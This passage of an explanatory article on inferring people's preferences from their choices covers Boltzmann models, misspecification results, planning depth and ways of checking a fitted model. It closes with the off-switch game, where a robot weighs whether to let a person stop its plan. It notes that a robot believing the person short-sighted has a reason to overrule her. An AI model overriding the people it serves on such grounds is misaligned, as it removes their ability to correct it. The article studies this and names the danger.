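| Anti-rational: β = −1, sees both meals | Roll −4, lunch −5 | Take her to the bakery |
| Indifferent: turns right 73% of the time out of habit | Zero for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: β = 1, h = 1 | 1 for turning right, nothing for either meal | Help her turn right |

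An anti-rational Ana tends to choose what she wants least. An indifferent Ana follows her default probabilities, as in Ortega and Braun's model at β = 0. Since she would behave the same way under any reward, her row in the table could contain any numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

They also cite a limit on what a robot can achieve without further assumptions. Whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. For example, it can reach that limit by tossing a coin to choose between the bakery and the restaurant.

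Watching Ana in more places would not help, because an anti-rational Ana with reversed rewards would choose just as a rational Ana with the original rewards does. Each choice is equally likely under both explanations, so no choice changes the odds between them. An observer who starts by giving anti-rationality a one-in-a-million chance will still give it that chance, however many of Ana's choices they see.

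### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work for inferring preferences from choices. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

Any pair of planner and reward that fits Ana's behaviour must reproduce it, so the pair's program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The indifferent pair is hardly longer than that shortest program, because its planner is a copy of the behaviour and its reward is zero. The anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one, because it differs only by a minus sign in the planner and another in the reward.

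The proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. Without that assumption, someone could invent a language that makes any explanation they favour the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and found that the problem remains. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the indifferent pair, but not a reversed pair, because its complexity is divided in the same way as the original's.

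Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a real person is more complex than these odd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state the size of every such bias. They offer the claim about complexity only as a conjecture, but their result about reversed rewards does not depend on it.

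### Do modest assumptions suffice?

People infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as a reasonable planner or a likely reward. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but they hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will suffice to infer preferences.

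It seems reasonable to assume that Ana's β is positive, that she has no habit of turning one way, and that she cares about meals, not turns. These assumptions exclude every row of the table except the first, but they leave open the two explanations that fitted her choices at both forks: a mixture of planning depths with lunch worth 5, and discounting with lunch worth 7.2. She prefers lunch to the roll under both explanations, so a robot that only has to choose which of the two meals to fetch will choose correctly.

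The same assumptions do not settle how much Ana values lunch at the original fork, where she nearly always turns left. If she looks three steps ahead, she values lunch less than the roll, but if she looks only two steps ahead, her choices are consistent with any value for lunch. Deciding between these interpretations requires an assumption about her planning depth, and that assumption is substantial because depth varies between people and situations.

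### What Boltzmann choices reveal

Suppose Ana follows the Boltzmann rule with optimal Q-values, and the observer knows her discount factor and the probability of every event. After seeing unlimited choices, the observer can rank all policies from best to worst by her standards, but can't determine her exact reward, because two kinds of change to it have no effect on what she does.

One is *potential shaping*, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each state and changes the reward for every step:

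new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a whole route, the amount each step adds for the next state cancels the amount the following step subtracts. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(starting state) remains, and this is the same for every route. For example, Ana's deposit of 90, which she gets back as 100 when γ = 0.9, corresponds to Φ = −100 while the deposit is held.

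The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering its expected reward. The noodle stall opens one day in ten, so Ana's walk there is worth 1 on average if she gets 10 when it is open and 0 when it is closed. The walk is also worth 1 if she gets 1 from the walk itself and does not care about the stall. She buys the sandwich worth 6 just as often in both cases.

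*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by these two changes and multiplication by a positive number. For a known β, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann behaviour exactly when they differ only by the two changes. Boltzmann choices therefore determine how Ana's reward ranks policies in the same environment, but not necessarily in a new one. If the stall starts opening nine days in ten, the walk is worth 9 to Ana if she wants noodles, but still 1 if she likes walking. A robot that learned from her old choices could not predict whether she now prefers the stall to the sandwich bar.

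### Which errors in β are harmless

Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β, which only rescales the inferred reward, is the only kind of error in the Boltzmann model that never changes the ranking of policies. The ranking still doesn't change even if the true β depends on the reward, as it would if Ana took more care when lunch mattered more to her overall, as long as β is the same in every state.

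If the observer needs only the best policy and not a full ranking, much weaker assumptions suffice. It is enough that in every state Ana takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes, so her β can differ between states. The observer will overestimate reward differences where she is careful and underestimate them where she is careless, but will still identify the best action in each state.

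This guarantee requires a reward flexible enough to match the observed behaviour exactly. The observer of Ben, Carla and Dev had no such reward because each dish had to have the same value on every menu. As a result, differences in β reversed a preference.

Short lookahead violates even the weaker condition. When lunch is worth 8 and Ana looks two steps ahead, she most often turns left at the original fork, which is not the best action.

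### Wrong discount factors and wrong probabilities

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a reward whose best policy differs from the true reward's best policy. Their 2024 result on hidden deposits and refunds showed that even a nearly correct discount factor does not always lead to nearly correct rankings, contrary to what they had presumed.

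For that result, Skalse and Abate measured how different two rewards are by removing the effects of potential shaping and of moving reward between chance outcomes, scaling both rewards to the same length, and taking half the distance between them. This measure is 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically and 1 for exact opposites. They proved that even an arbitrarily small error in γ makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. They describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula the angle between them is 60 degrees, not 90, so the rewards still have something in common.

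They proved the same for errors about what actions lead to. Suppose Ana would gain 1,000 from finding the noodle stall open and lose 110 from finding it closed. If the chance that it is open is 10%, the walk has an expected reward of 1. An observer who believes the chance is 11% would calculate 12.1 from the same rewards and expect her to skip the sandwich. When she buys it, the observer has to explain her choice by inferring different rewards. Large gains and losses that nearly cancel would be strange for lunch but are more plausible in investment.

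If only one event in the task carries reward, using the wrong discount factor doesn't change which policy is best.

### When preferences change over time

All of these results assume a constant discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, allow the weight on a reward to depend on its delay in any way, which covers both hyperbolic discounting and a strict cutoff. They conclude that when people discount in these ways, their choices do not in general contain enough information to identify the best policy, even when the observer has the right model.

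For example, suppose Ana looks two steps ahead at the original fork and has no further choices after turning right. Then we cannot tell whether her best policy is to turn left or right, even if we observe an unlimited number of her choices.

The best policy can also be unclear. In an example from the paper, a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and the later benefits have 30. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so she doesn't exercise. Only a constant discount factor always avoids such reversals.

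If a woman buys a gym membership but goes home instead of exercising, a robot's designer could treat going home as the mistake and have the robot encourage her to exercise, or treat the purchase as the mistake and have it cancel the membership. Her choices fit both views, so the designer has to decide which of her preferences the robot should serve.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

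Hong and colleagues offer a more hopeful result, but they also find a bad case. In tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing how hard to push a lever, a tiny difference between the person and the model at the observed actions can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its maximum.

To exclude such cases, they assume *strong log-concavity*. This means that as the reward changes, the log-probability of each choice curves downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. They then prove that

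expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The *KL divergence* between the person and the model is the average, over the person's choices, of the log of the ratio between the choice's true probability and the probability under the model. Hong and colleagues average this over the situations the person meets, using her true reward. They also assume that the correct model would recover the true reward from the data, so the limit covers only the error from using the wrong model.

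With unlimited data, the observer picks the reward that makes the choices most likely under the model. Because of the curvature, the true reward fits worse than this one by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. The true reward's fit falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the KL divergence, so the gap between the two rewards' fits is at most that divergence. The squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

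Suppose lunch at the original fork is worth 8 and the observer knows only that it is worth between 0 and 8. Ana plans all the way ahead with γ = 0.8, but the observer assumes γ = 0.9 and infers that lunch is worth 6.3, a squared error of 2.8. Here c is about 0.007 and the divergence is 0.13, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 37. This limit is loose, but it excludes the worst errors, since the largest possible squared error is 64.

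The corollary for myopia replaces the actual divergence with an upper bound calculated from the error in γ. In this example, the bound is 160, while the actual divergence is 0.13. The resulting bound on the error in the value of lunch is far above 64 and therefore useless.

Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid with an unknown reward θ, where the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. That value is 8 whether θ is 2 or 8, so moving up can be equally attractive under two very different rewards.

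### Tests with simulated and real players

Besides myopic people, Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often their moves in a grid would go wrong. They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and had the observer infer the pad's position from the player's actions. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as behaviour moved away from the model.

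The researchers then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and treated it as the true human. The observer started with a model of near-perfect play, and the researchers mixed in more and more of the imitation policy. The observer inferred the pad's position more accurately as its model came closer to the human policy.

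This is some evidence that the simulated results apply to real mistakes. But the researchers improved the model by adding the correct answer to it, and a designer who refines a model by guesswork may not approach human behaviour so directly. The observer also had to infer only one number.

### Why the two groups disagree

The two groups measure errors in the inferred reward differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the true and inferred values. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be small when two rewards rank policies in opposite ways, and large when they rank them identically. If the roll is worth 4 and lunch 4.1, an observer who infers 3.9 for lunch has a squared error of only 0.04 but wrongly concludes that Ana prefers the roll. If lunch is worth 8, an observer who infers 80 has a squared error of 5,184 but still sends her to the right place.

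Skalse and Abate's measure has the opposite weakness, because it does not account for how much is at stake. They prove that under any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann rule, rewards that are almost as far apart as possible by their measure can produce almost identical behaviour. If lunch is worth 4.001, Ana turns right 50.025% of the time, and if it is worth 3.999, she turns right 49.975% of the time. Their measure treats these rewards as exact opposites at the fork, yet she loses only a thousandth of a unit if a robot confuses them. But the measure is useful for hidden deposits and refunds, where an undetected error can be larger than the rewards that matter.

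Hong and colleagues assume that a unique reward fits the data best and that behaviour responds to every part of that reward, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate reply that real data rarely single out one reward and that it is unclear how often log-concavity holds.

Finally, Hong and colleagues' positive result concerns an average over situations under the true reward, whereas Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that holds for every reward. The average result offers some reassurance to a designer who wants to learn the value of a known restaurant. It offers much less to one who fits a neural network that can assign a reward to every step, because such a network can represent the hidden deposits and refunds that Skalse and Abate warn about.

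### Evidence that can settle more

Watching a person in several environments helps identify their reward when the planner is known. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reduced the ambiguity about reward this way in 2021. Suppose the noodle stall used to open one day in ten and now opens every other day, and Ana's choices imply that the walk was worth 1 before and 5 now. The only rewards that fit both values are 10 when the stall is open and 0 when it is closed.

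The choices of people with different planning horizons can reveal different parts of a shared reward, as Yao and colleagues' method requires. If Ana looks two steps ahead and Ben looks three, Ben's choices at the original fork reveal the value of lunch, while Ana's don't.

Neither approach rules out a reversed planner, because people could be anti-rational in every environment and all share the same reversed reward. A researcher can rule it out in a task where the reward is known. If the researcher pays Ana for collecting blue tokens and she collects them, she is not anti-rational in that task. The researcher can also measure her planning depth by placing the tokens at different distances. To apply the results to her lunches, the observer must assume that she plans the same way for food as for tokens.

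Asking her can distinguish a reward she doesn't want from one she didn't notice. If she says she would have walked to the restaurant had she thought of it, her left turns are no longer evidence that she dislikes it. But the observer must assume she understands the question and answers sincerely. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so her answers are evidence about her reward, not a direct measurement of it.

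One proposal is to look inside the decision process as well. Suppose Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better cards. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were good or bad. Since Alice is a person, we would first have to work out what her brain activity represents, which requires further assumptions.

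### People who are still learning

Every result so far assumes that the person's way of choosing is fixed, but Ana may still be finding out which dishes she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone whose choices are improving. The observer sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it.

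They first assume only that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. An observer can then learn what is best for her by predicting that she most wants whatever she chose last time. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this prediction loses at most 1 more in total than she lost through her own mistakes. But the observer may never learn how much she values the other options. If she orders chicken from the first day and never tries anything else, chicken may be the only dish she likes, or she may like every dish equally.

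They obtain a stronger result for a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule with a known, fixed β and whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer counts how often she chooses each option and works backwards:

reward of a dish = (1/β) × (log of its share of orders − average log share over all dishes) + constant

If β = 1 and Ana orders chicken 66.5% of the time, tofu 24.5% and beef 9%, the formula gives them values of 1, 0 and −1, up to an added constant. Her early experiments distort the shares, but they matter less as she orders more lunches. If her own estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. The same holds in tasks with many states, if errors are given less weight in states she has rarely visited.

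The guarantee is weaker when β is low, because small errors in the shares then imply large errors in reward. It is also weaker when she almost never chooses some option, which often happens when β is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that an observer can also learn to predict a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities.

The result could cover some people with short lookahead. If Ana looks two steps ahead but learns accurate leaf values from experience, her choices will approach those of a full planner. If her leaf value stays at zero, her choices will not approach a full planner's, and the observer's estimate of what lunch is worth will stay wrong no matter how many choices the observer sees. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave such lasting limits on human rationality to future work.

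### Is there a single reward to find?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. A single reward function puts everything a person values on one scale, but some of her values may have no common scale, and she may form some preferences only when she has to choose. In that case, there is no single true reward function for better data to reveal.

Suppose Ana has two job offers, one near her family and one with more interesting work, and is equally likely to take either. The first employer then adds £500 a year, and the probabilities don't change. With a fixed β, a Boltzmann observer infers that £500 is worth nothing to her. Yet she would always take the better-paid of two jobs that differed only by £500 in salary, so no single reward function with a fixed β fits both patterns.

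The observer could let β vary between comparisons, as Xing does, and say that the chooser has a hidden preference between the jobs but cannot work out what it is. The same choices also fit the view that she has no such preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected could agree on, rather than try to satisfy inferred preferences.

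The best reply is that a reward need not represent everything a person values. Kim and colleagues claim only that theirs summarises a person's values within one environment, and one number per dish may be enough for a robot that fetches lunch. For harder choices, the observer can keep a set of rewards, some with more weight on family and others with more on interesting work, and let the robot act alone only when they all favour the same action. The robot would accept the extra £500 for Ana but leave the choice of job to her.

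This reply gives up the idea of a single true reward, but it still requires a model of how Ana plans. If she never looked far enough ahead to see the restaurant, an observer who assumes she did could still exclude from the set every reward under which she likes it.

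## Checking the fitted model and deciding how far to rely on it

Ana's choices can often show that a model of her is wrong, although they cannot prove it right. Before a robot acts on an inferred reward, its designer should look for signs of failure in the pattern of her mistakes, the fitted β and simulations.

### Do mistakes follow the reward gap or the search?

Under the Boltzmann rule, an action's probability depends on its value and, as Jacob and colleagues point out, not on how hard that value is to find. If Ana's mistakes are noise, she should make more of them when two options are closer in value, but not when the better option becomes harder to find and the gap in value stays the same.

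The table shows how often Ana turns left toward a roll worth 4 when the lunch on the right is worth more. β is 1 in every column.

| Lunch | Steps to the restaurant | Noise only | h = 2, leaf value 0 | Discount factor γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 27% | 27% | 62% |
| 8 | 2 | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| 5 | 3 | 27% | 98% | 82% |
| 8 | 3 | 2% | 98% | 52% |

The noise model fails if Ana makes more mistakes at greater distances when the reward gap is the same. If the gap also stops affecting her choices beyond some distance, she probably has a planning cutoff. If the gap and the distance both affect her choices throughout, she is more likely to be discounting.

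To run this check, the designer must know the rewards, or at least offer the same lunch at both distances. If Ana dislikes walking, a longer route is worth less to her, so it is better to keep the walk the same length and add side streets that make the restaurant harder to find. Ana could pass the check without planning far ahead, because with accurate leaf values she would pass it at any planning depth.

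### Does she repeat the same mistake?

Suppose Ana regularly passes ten forks, each with a roll worth 4 and a lunch worth 8. The restaurant is three steps away at two of the forks and nearer at the rest. With h = 2, she makes a mistake on 21% of her visits. If her mistakes were independent and equally likely at every fork, she would make a mistake on two successive visits to the same fork 4% of the time. She does so 19% of the time, and after one mistake at a fork, she makes another on her next visit 92% of the time.

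The model fails this check if, among choices with similar reward gaps, people repeat a mistake much more often than they make mistakes overall. This result rules out independent noise but leaves most other explanations open. Ana would also keep turning left if she did so from habit, wrongly believed the restaurant was closed, or disliked the food.

### A model that expects repeated mistakes

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) presents a model for people who repeat their choices. It describes a commuter who has three routes to work, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1, and takes the first route four days in a row. If the rewards are known, those four days don't change the Boltzmann model's prediction. With β = 1, it still predicts the second route for day five, with a probability of e⁵ ÷ (e⁴ + e⁵ + e), or 72%.

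Their alternative assumes that the person chooses a whole policy instead of making a fresh choice each day:

weight of a policy = exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

For the commuter, a policy is a set of probabilities a, b and c for the three routes. After four days on the first route, each policy's weight is also multiplied by the probability it gave to those four choices:

exp(4a + 5b + c) × a⁴

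Averaging a over all policies with these weights gives a 73% chance of the first route on day five, the figure that Laidlaw and Dragan report. Before any choices are observed, the same model gives the second route a 46% chance and the first 35%. A single day on the first route raises that route's probability to 52%.

Most tasks have far too many policies to average over directly. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers and returns a probability for each action. Each list produces a different policy. They trained the network to make these policies rewarding and varied, using a second network to measure the variety. Then they sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a third network to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

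The method was tested on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The reward was known, and each game lasted about three minutes. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing. The new model predicted play nearly as well as a network trained to imitate people, although it had learned only from simulated games and the earlier moves of the game it was predicting.

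Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions, the Boltzmann model did better but was still behind the other two. The new model was slightly less accurate than the imitator on the remaining actions. The researchers then paired a simulated human player with robots trained with each model. Robots trained with the new model consistently outscored those trained with the Boltzmann model, but letting them remember their partner's earlier actions made little difference.

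Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference too, but they left that to future work. A calculation at Ana's original fork suggests how much it might help. Suppose lunch is worth either 8 or 0, β is 1, and she turns left ten times. Under the Boltzmann model with full lookahead, the odds against 8 are about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Under the policy model, they are 28 to 1 and never exceed 55 to 1, however often she turns left. The Boltzmann model gives odds of 55 to 1 after a single left turn.

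The policy model therefore avoids counting the same mistake many times. But it still assumes that better policies are more likely, so it treats Ana's habit as evidence against her wanting the lunch, even if she never looked far enough ahead to see it.

### Does the fitted β jump between tasks?

If the model is right, β should be about the same in every task that uses the same units of reward. The designer can check this by fitting β separately to each task, using known rewards.

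Suppose Ana has h = 2 and the designer fits a model with full lookahead. When the restaurant is two steps away, the fitted β is 1. When it is three steps away, the fitted β is −4 if lunch is worth 5 and −1 if lunch is worth 8. A designer who allows only positive values of β will get an estimate close to zero and may conclude that Ana was hardly paying attention.

Small differences in β between tasks mean little, since one extra mistake in twenty choices can change β by a third. A person's β can also truly change, for example when they are tired, but tiredness should increase mistakes at short distances as well as long ones. A stable β does not prove that the model is good, as Ghosal and colleagues found with very myopic simulated people.

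### Can the method recover simulated choosers?

Before fitting real data, the designer can simulate people with known rewards and planning depths, give them the same situations and number of choices as the real people, and see whether the method recovers those values. If it fails even though the simulated people choose exactly as it assumes, there is too little data or the situations are too alike.

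A harder test simulates people who choose in ways the method doesn't assume, and checks whether the method still infers the right rewards, because it can get them wrong even when it fits the choices well. For example, at the near and far forks, a method that assumes planning depth varies would perfectly fit the choices of an Ana who discounts future rewards, but would estimate the value of lunch as 5 instead of 7.2.

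Simulation can also show what extra data would help. Ana's choices with the restaurant one step away would distinguish these two models. Starting from equal odds, the designer would need about 16 such choices to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct model if Ana discounts, and about 10 if her planning depth varies.

Jacob and colleagues ran only the easier kind of test in their mazes, which they describe as a check of feasibility under ideal conditions. A designer working with real people should also test the method on agents that discount future rewards, stop searching at random points, act from habit or have wrong leaf values. If the method infers different rewards from similar behaviour across these agents, the designer should report a range of rewards instead of one.

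### Why good predictions are not enough

A model that predicts Ana's choices well at the two forks can still lead a robot to do the wrong thing. Suppose a taxi could take her straight to the restaurant at a cost of 2 units. The trip would be worth 5.2 to her if lunch is worth 7.2, but only 3 if lunch is worth 5. The robot should call the taxi in the first case and get her the roll in the second.

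High accuracy may also come from choices that reveal nothing about the reward. A version of Laidlaw and Dragan's model with no information about the reward seemed to predict Overcooked players about as well as the full model, largely because it kept predicting "stay". It predicted poorly once they removed the "stay" actions. A designer should therefore measure accuracy on choices where the candidate rewards lead to different predictions.

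Hong and colleagues point out that a small difference between the true and inferred rewards can cause a large loss in some new environments. A better test is to change the environment, for example by moving the restaurant or closing a road, and predict Ana's choices before she makes them. If several models pass this test, the robot can ask her about the points on which they differ.

### Treating a falling β as a warning

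A robot can keep checking its model while it works. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model, not as a measure of how rational the person is. After each action, the robot updates its belief about β:

new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(observed action | β)

They found about ten candidate values of β were enough. Between updates, the robot moves its belief slightly back towards equal probabilities, so that recent actions count more than old ones. When the person does something to which the model assigned a low probability, the robot's estimate of β falls, the predictions spread out, and the robot keeps a greater distance.

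One test used 48 recorded walks by 16 people. A simulated quadcopter had to cross the same space, using plans with an estimated collision risk of at most 1%. The test compared a robot that adapted β with robots whose β was fixed at 0.05 or 10.

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots did about equally well.
- When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive robot kept further away from them and also reached its goal sooner.
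- When people walked to a goal that the robot did not know about, the adaptive robot was several seconds faster and came no closer to them.

The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated robot, so the tests give little evidence about how people and robots adjust to each other. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses a similar update with a high and a low value of β. The designer chooses the low value based on how wide a range of actions the robot should guard against when confidence in its model is low.

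At Ana's fork, suppose the robot believes that lunch is worth 8 and considers β = 1 and β = 0.05 equally likely. It predicts a 77% chance that she will turn right. After she turns left once, the probability that β is 1 drops to 4%, and the predicted chance that she will turn right next time drops to 57%. More left turns would never take that prediction below 55%, so the robot learns that its model is unreliable but still expects Ana to turn right.

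Fisac and colleagues suggest using a drop in confidence as a cue to re-estimate the rest of the model. This is reasonable when a walker may have a new goal, but it can go wrong when the cause is short lookahead. If the robot lowers its estimate of lunch's reward from 8 to 0, the left turns become likely again, β rises, and the warning disappears, even though the robot is now wrong about what Ana wants. For the same reason, β may never fall if the robot learns the reward from the start. When β falls, the robot should stop updating the reward and consider other explanations, including short lookahead.

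### Questions that separate depth from preference

Repeatedly watching Ana at the same fork is a slow way to find out why she turns left. Suppose the lunch is worth either 8 or 0 to her and her planning depth is fixed at either 2 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely at the start. After one left turn, a second observation at the fork provides about 0.002 bits of information about whether she likes the lunch. Asking her to choose between a roll and the lunch, with both in front of her, provides about 0.8 bits. If she picks the lunch, there is a 95% chance both that she likes it and that she looked only two steps ahead at the fork.

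Other questions help rule out impatience. The table shows what Ana would usually do for each reason she might have for turning left.

| Why she turns left | The robot tells her about the restaurant at the fork | The restaurant moves to one step away | The robot offers her both meals now |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't like the lunch | Turns left | Turns left | Takes the roll |
| She looks only two steps ahead | Turns right | Turns right | Takes the lunch |
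| She likes the lunch but discounts it heavily | Turns left | Turns right | Takes the lunch |

Making the lunch visible separates short lookahead from the other two explanations, but it does not show whether Ana dislikes the lunch or finds it too far away. Shortening the delay or asking her for a comparison distinguishes those two. The robot has to describe the restaurant neutrally, because she might take "there is a restaurant on the right" as advice. Jacob and colleagues suggest that a robot that knows how far someone plans could also help by giving a hint at the start of the route. Such a hint is useful only after the robot knows where Ana wants to go.

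Recent methods let a robot decide what to ask about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and another person. The robot then sorts the features into those the person handled carefully, those they neglected, and those that probably do not matter. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that the third has almost no effect on the reward. It can then ask for the comparison that should reduce its uncertainty most, usually one about a neglected feature.

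The robot also tells the person which features to focus on. Its model of the person's choices has a separate β for each feature and sets β to zero for features the robot did not mention. In simulation, this method of starting from the demonstrations did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the starting method and the explanations significantly improved the inferred reward, and they worked better together.

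The same approach might work when a person overlooks a distant outcome. The robot would discard its conclusion about that outcome, point the outcome out and ask about it. But Merker and colleagues did not test the approach on planning depth. Their method detects neglect from how features vary across demonstrations, so it could miss an oversight that Ana repeats in the same way every day. Setting β to zero for features the robot did not mention will also distort the inference if people still consider those features.

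### When to let the person decide

A robot can also propose an action and let the person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this is worthwhile for a robot that wants what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, which is worth U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Its incentive to wait is

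expected value of [P(person allows it | U) × U] − the larger of (expected U) and 0

If the person never makes mistakes, the robot's incentive to let her decide is never negative, because she allows the plan exactly when it is good for her. The incentive is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. In calculations with a bell-shaped belief about U, the plan's value to her, the incentive grew with the robot's uncertainty and shrank as the plan's expected value moved away from zero.

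A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the person to decide, and it loses something if the person might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

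Suppose a robot at the original fork plans to take Ana to the restaurant. If she stops it, she gets the roll instead. Lunch is worth 4 more than the roll if w is 8 and 4 less if w is 0. The table shows the robot's incentive to wait for her decision.

| The robot's model of Ana | 50% sure that w = 8 | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes mistakes | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| β = 1, full lookahead | 1.93 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
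| β = 0.1, full lookahead | 0.39 | −1.21 | −1.57 |
| β = 1, h = 2, leaf value 0 | 0 | −3.14 | −3.85 |

Short lookahead is worse than noise here, because a noisy Ana is still more likely to allow the plan when it is good for her. With h = 2, she foresees a roll if she stops the robot and nothing if she doesn't, so she stops it 98% of the time, whatever lunch is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting is never better than the robot's best alternative when the person's decision does not depend on U.

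This gives a robot that believes Ana is short-sighted a reason to overrule her, which is dangerous if the belief is wrong. It may be better to tell her about the restaurant before asking. If she then takes the lunch into account, the incentive for a robot that is 90% sure about the lunch rises from −3.14 to 0.33. By this calculation, that robot should explain and wait if it is at least 91% confident that she will take the lunch into account. A robot that is only 50% sure about the lunch gains from explaining even if she will probably ignore the explanation.

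Short lookahead can also make a person allow something harmful. Suppose the robot's plan gives Ana 4 units now and takes away 10 units three steps later, which is further ahead than she looks. She allows it 98% of the time. A robot that treats her permission as approval of the whole plan will conclude that she does not mind the later loss.

The robot's uncertainty depends on how it modelled Ana's earlier choices. After ten left turns, a robot that assumes full lookahead is almost certain that Ana dislikes the restaurant, so it does not offer to take her there and never finds out that it was wrong. A robot that allows for a fixed planning depth of either 2 or 3 still gives the lunch a one-in-three chance of being worth 8. It would gain 1.26 units on average by telling her about the restaurant and letting her choose.
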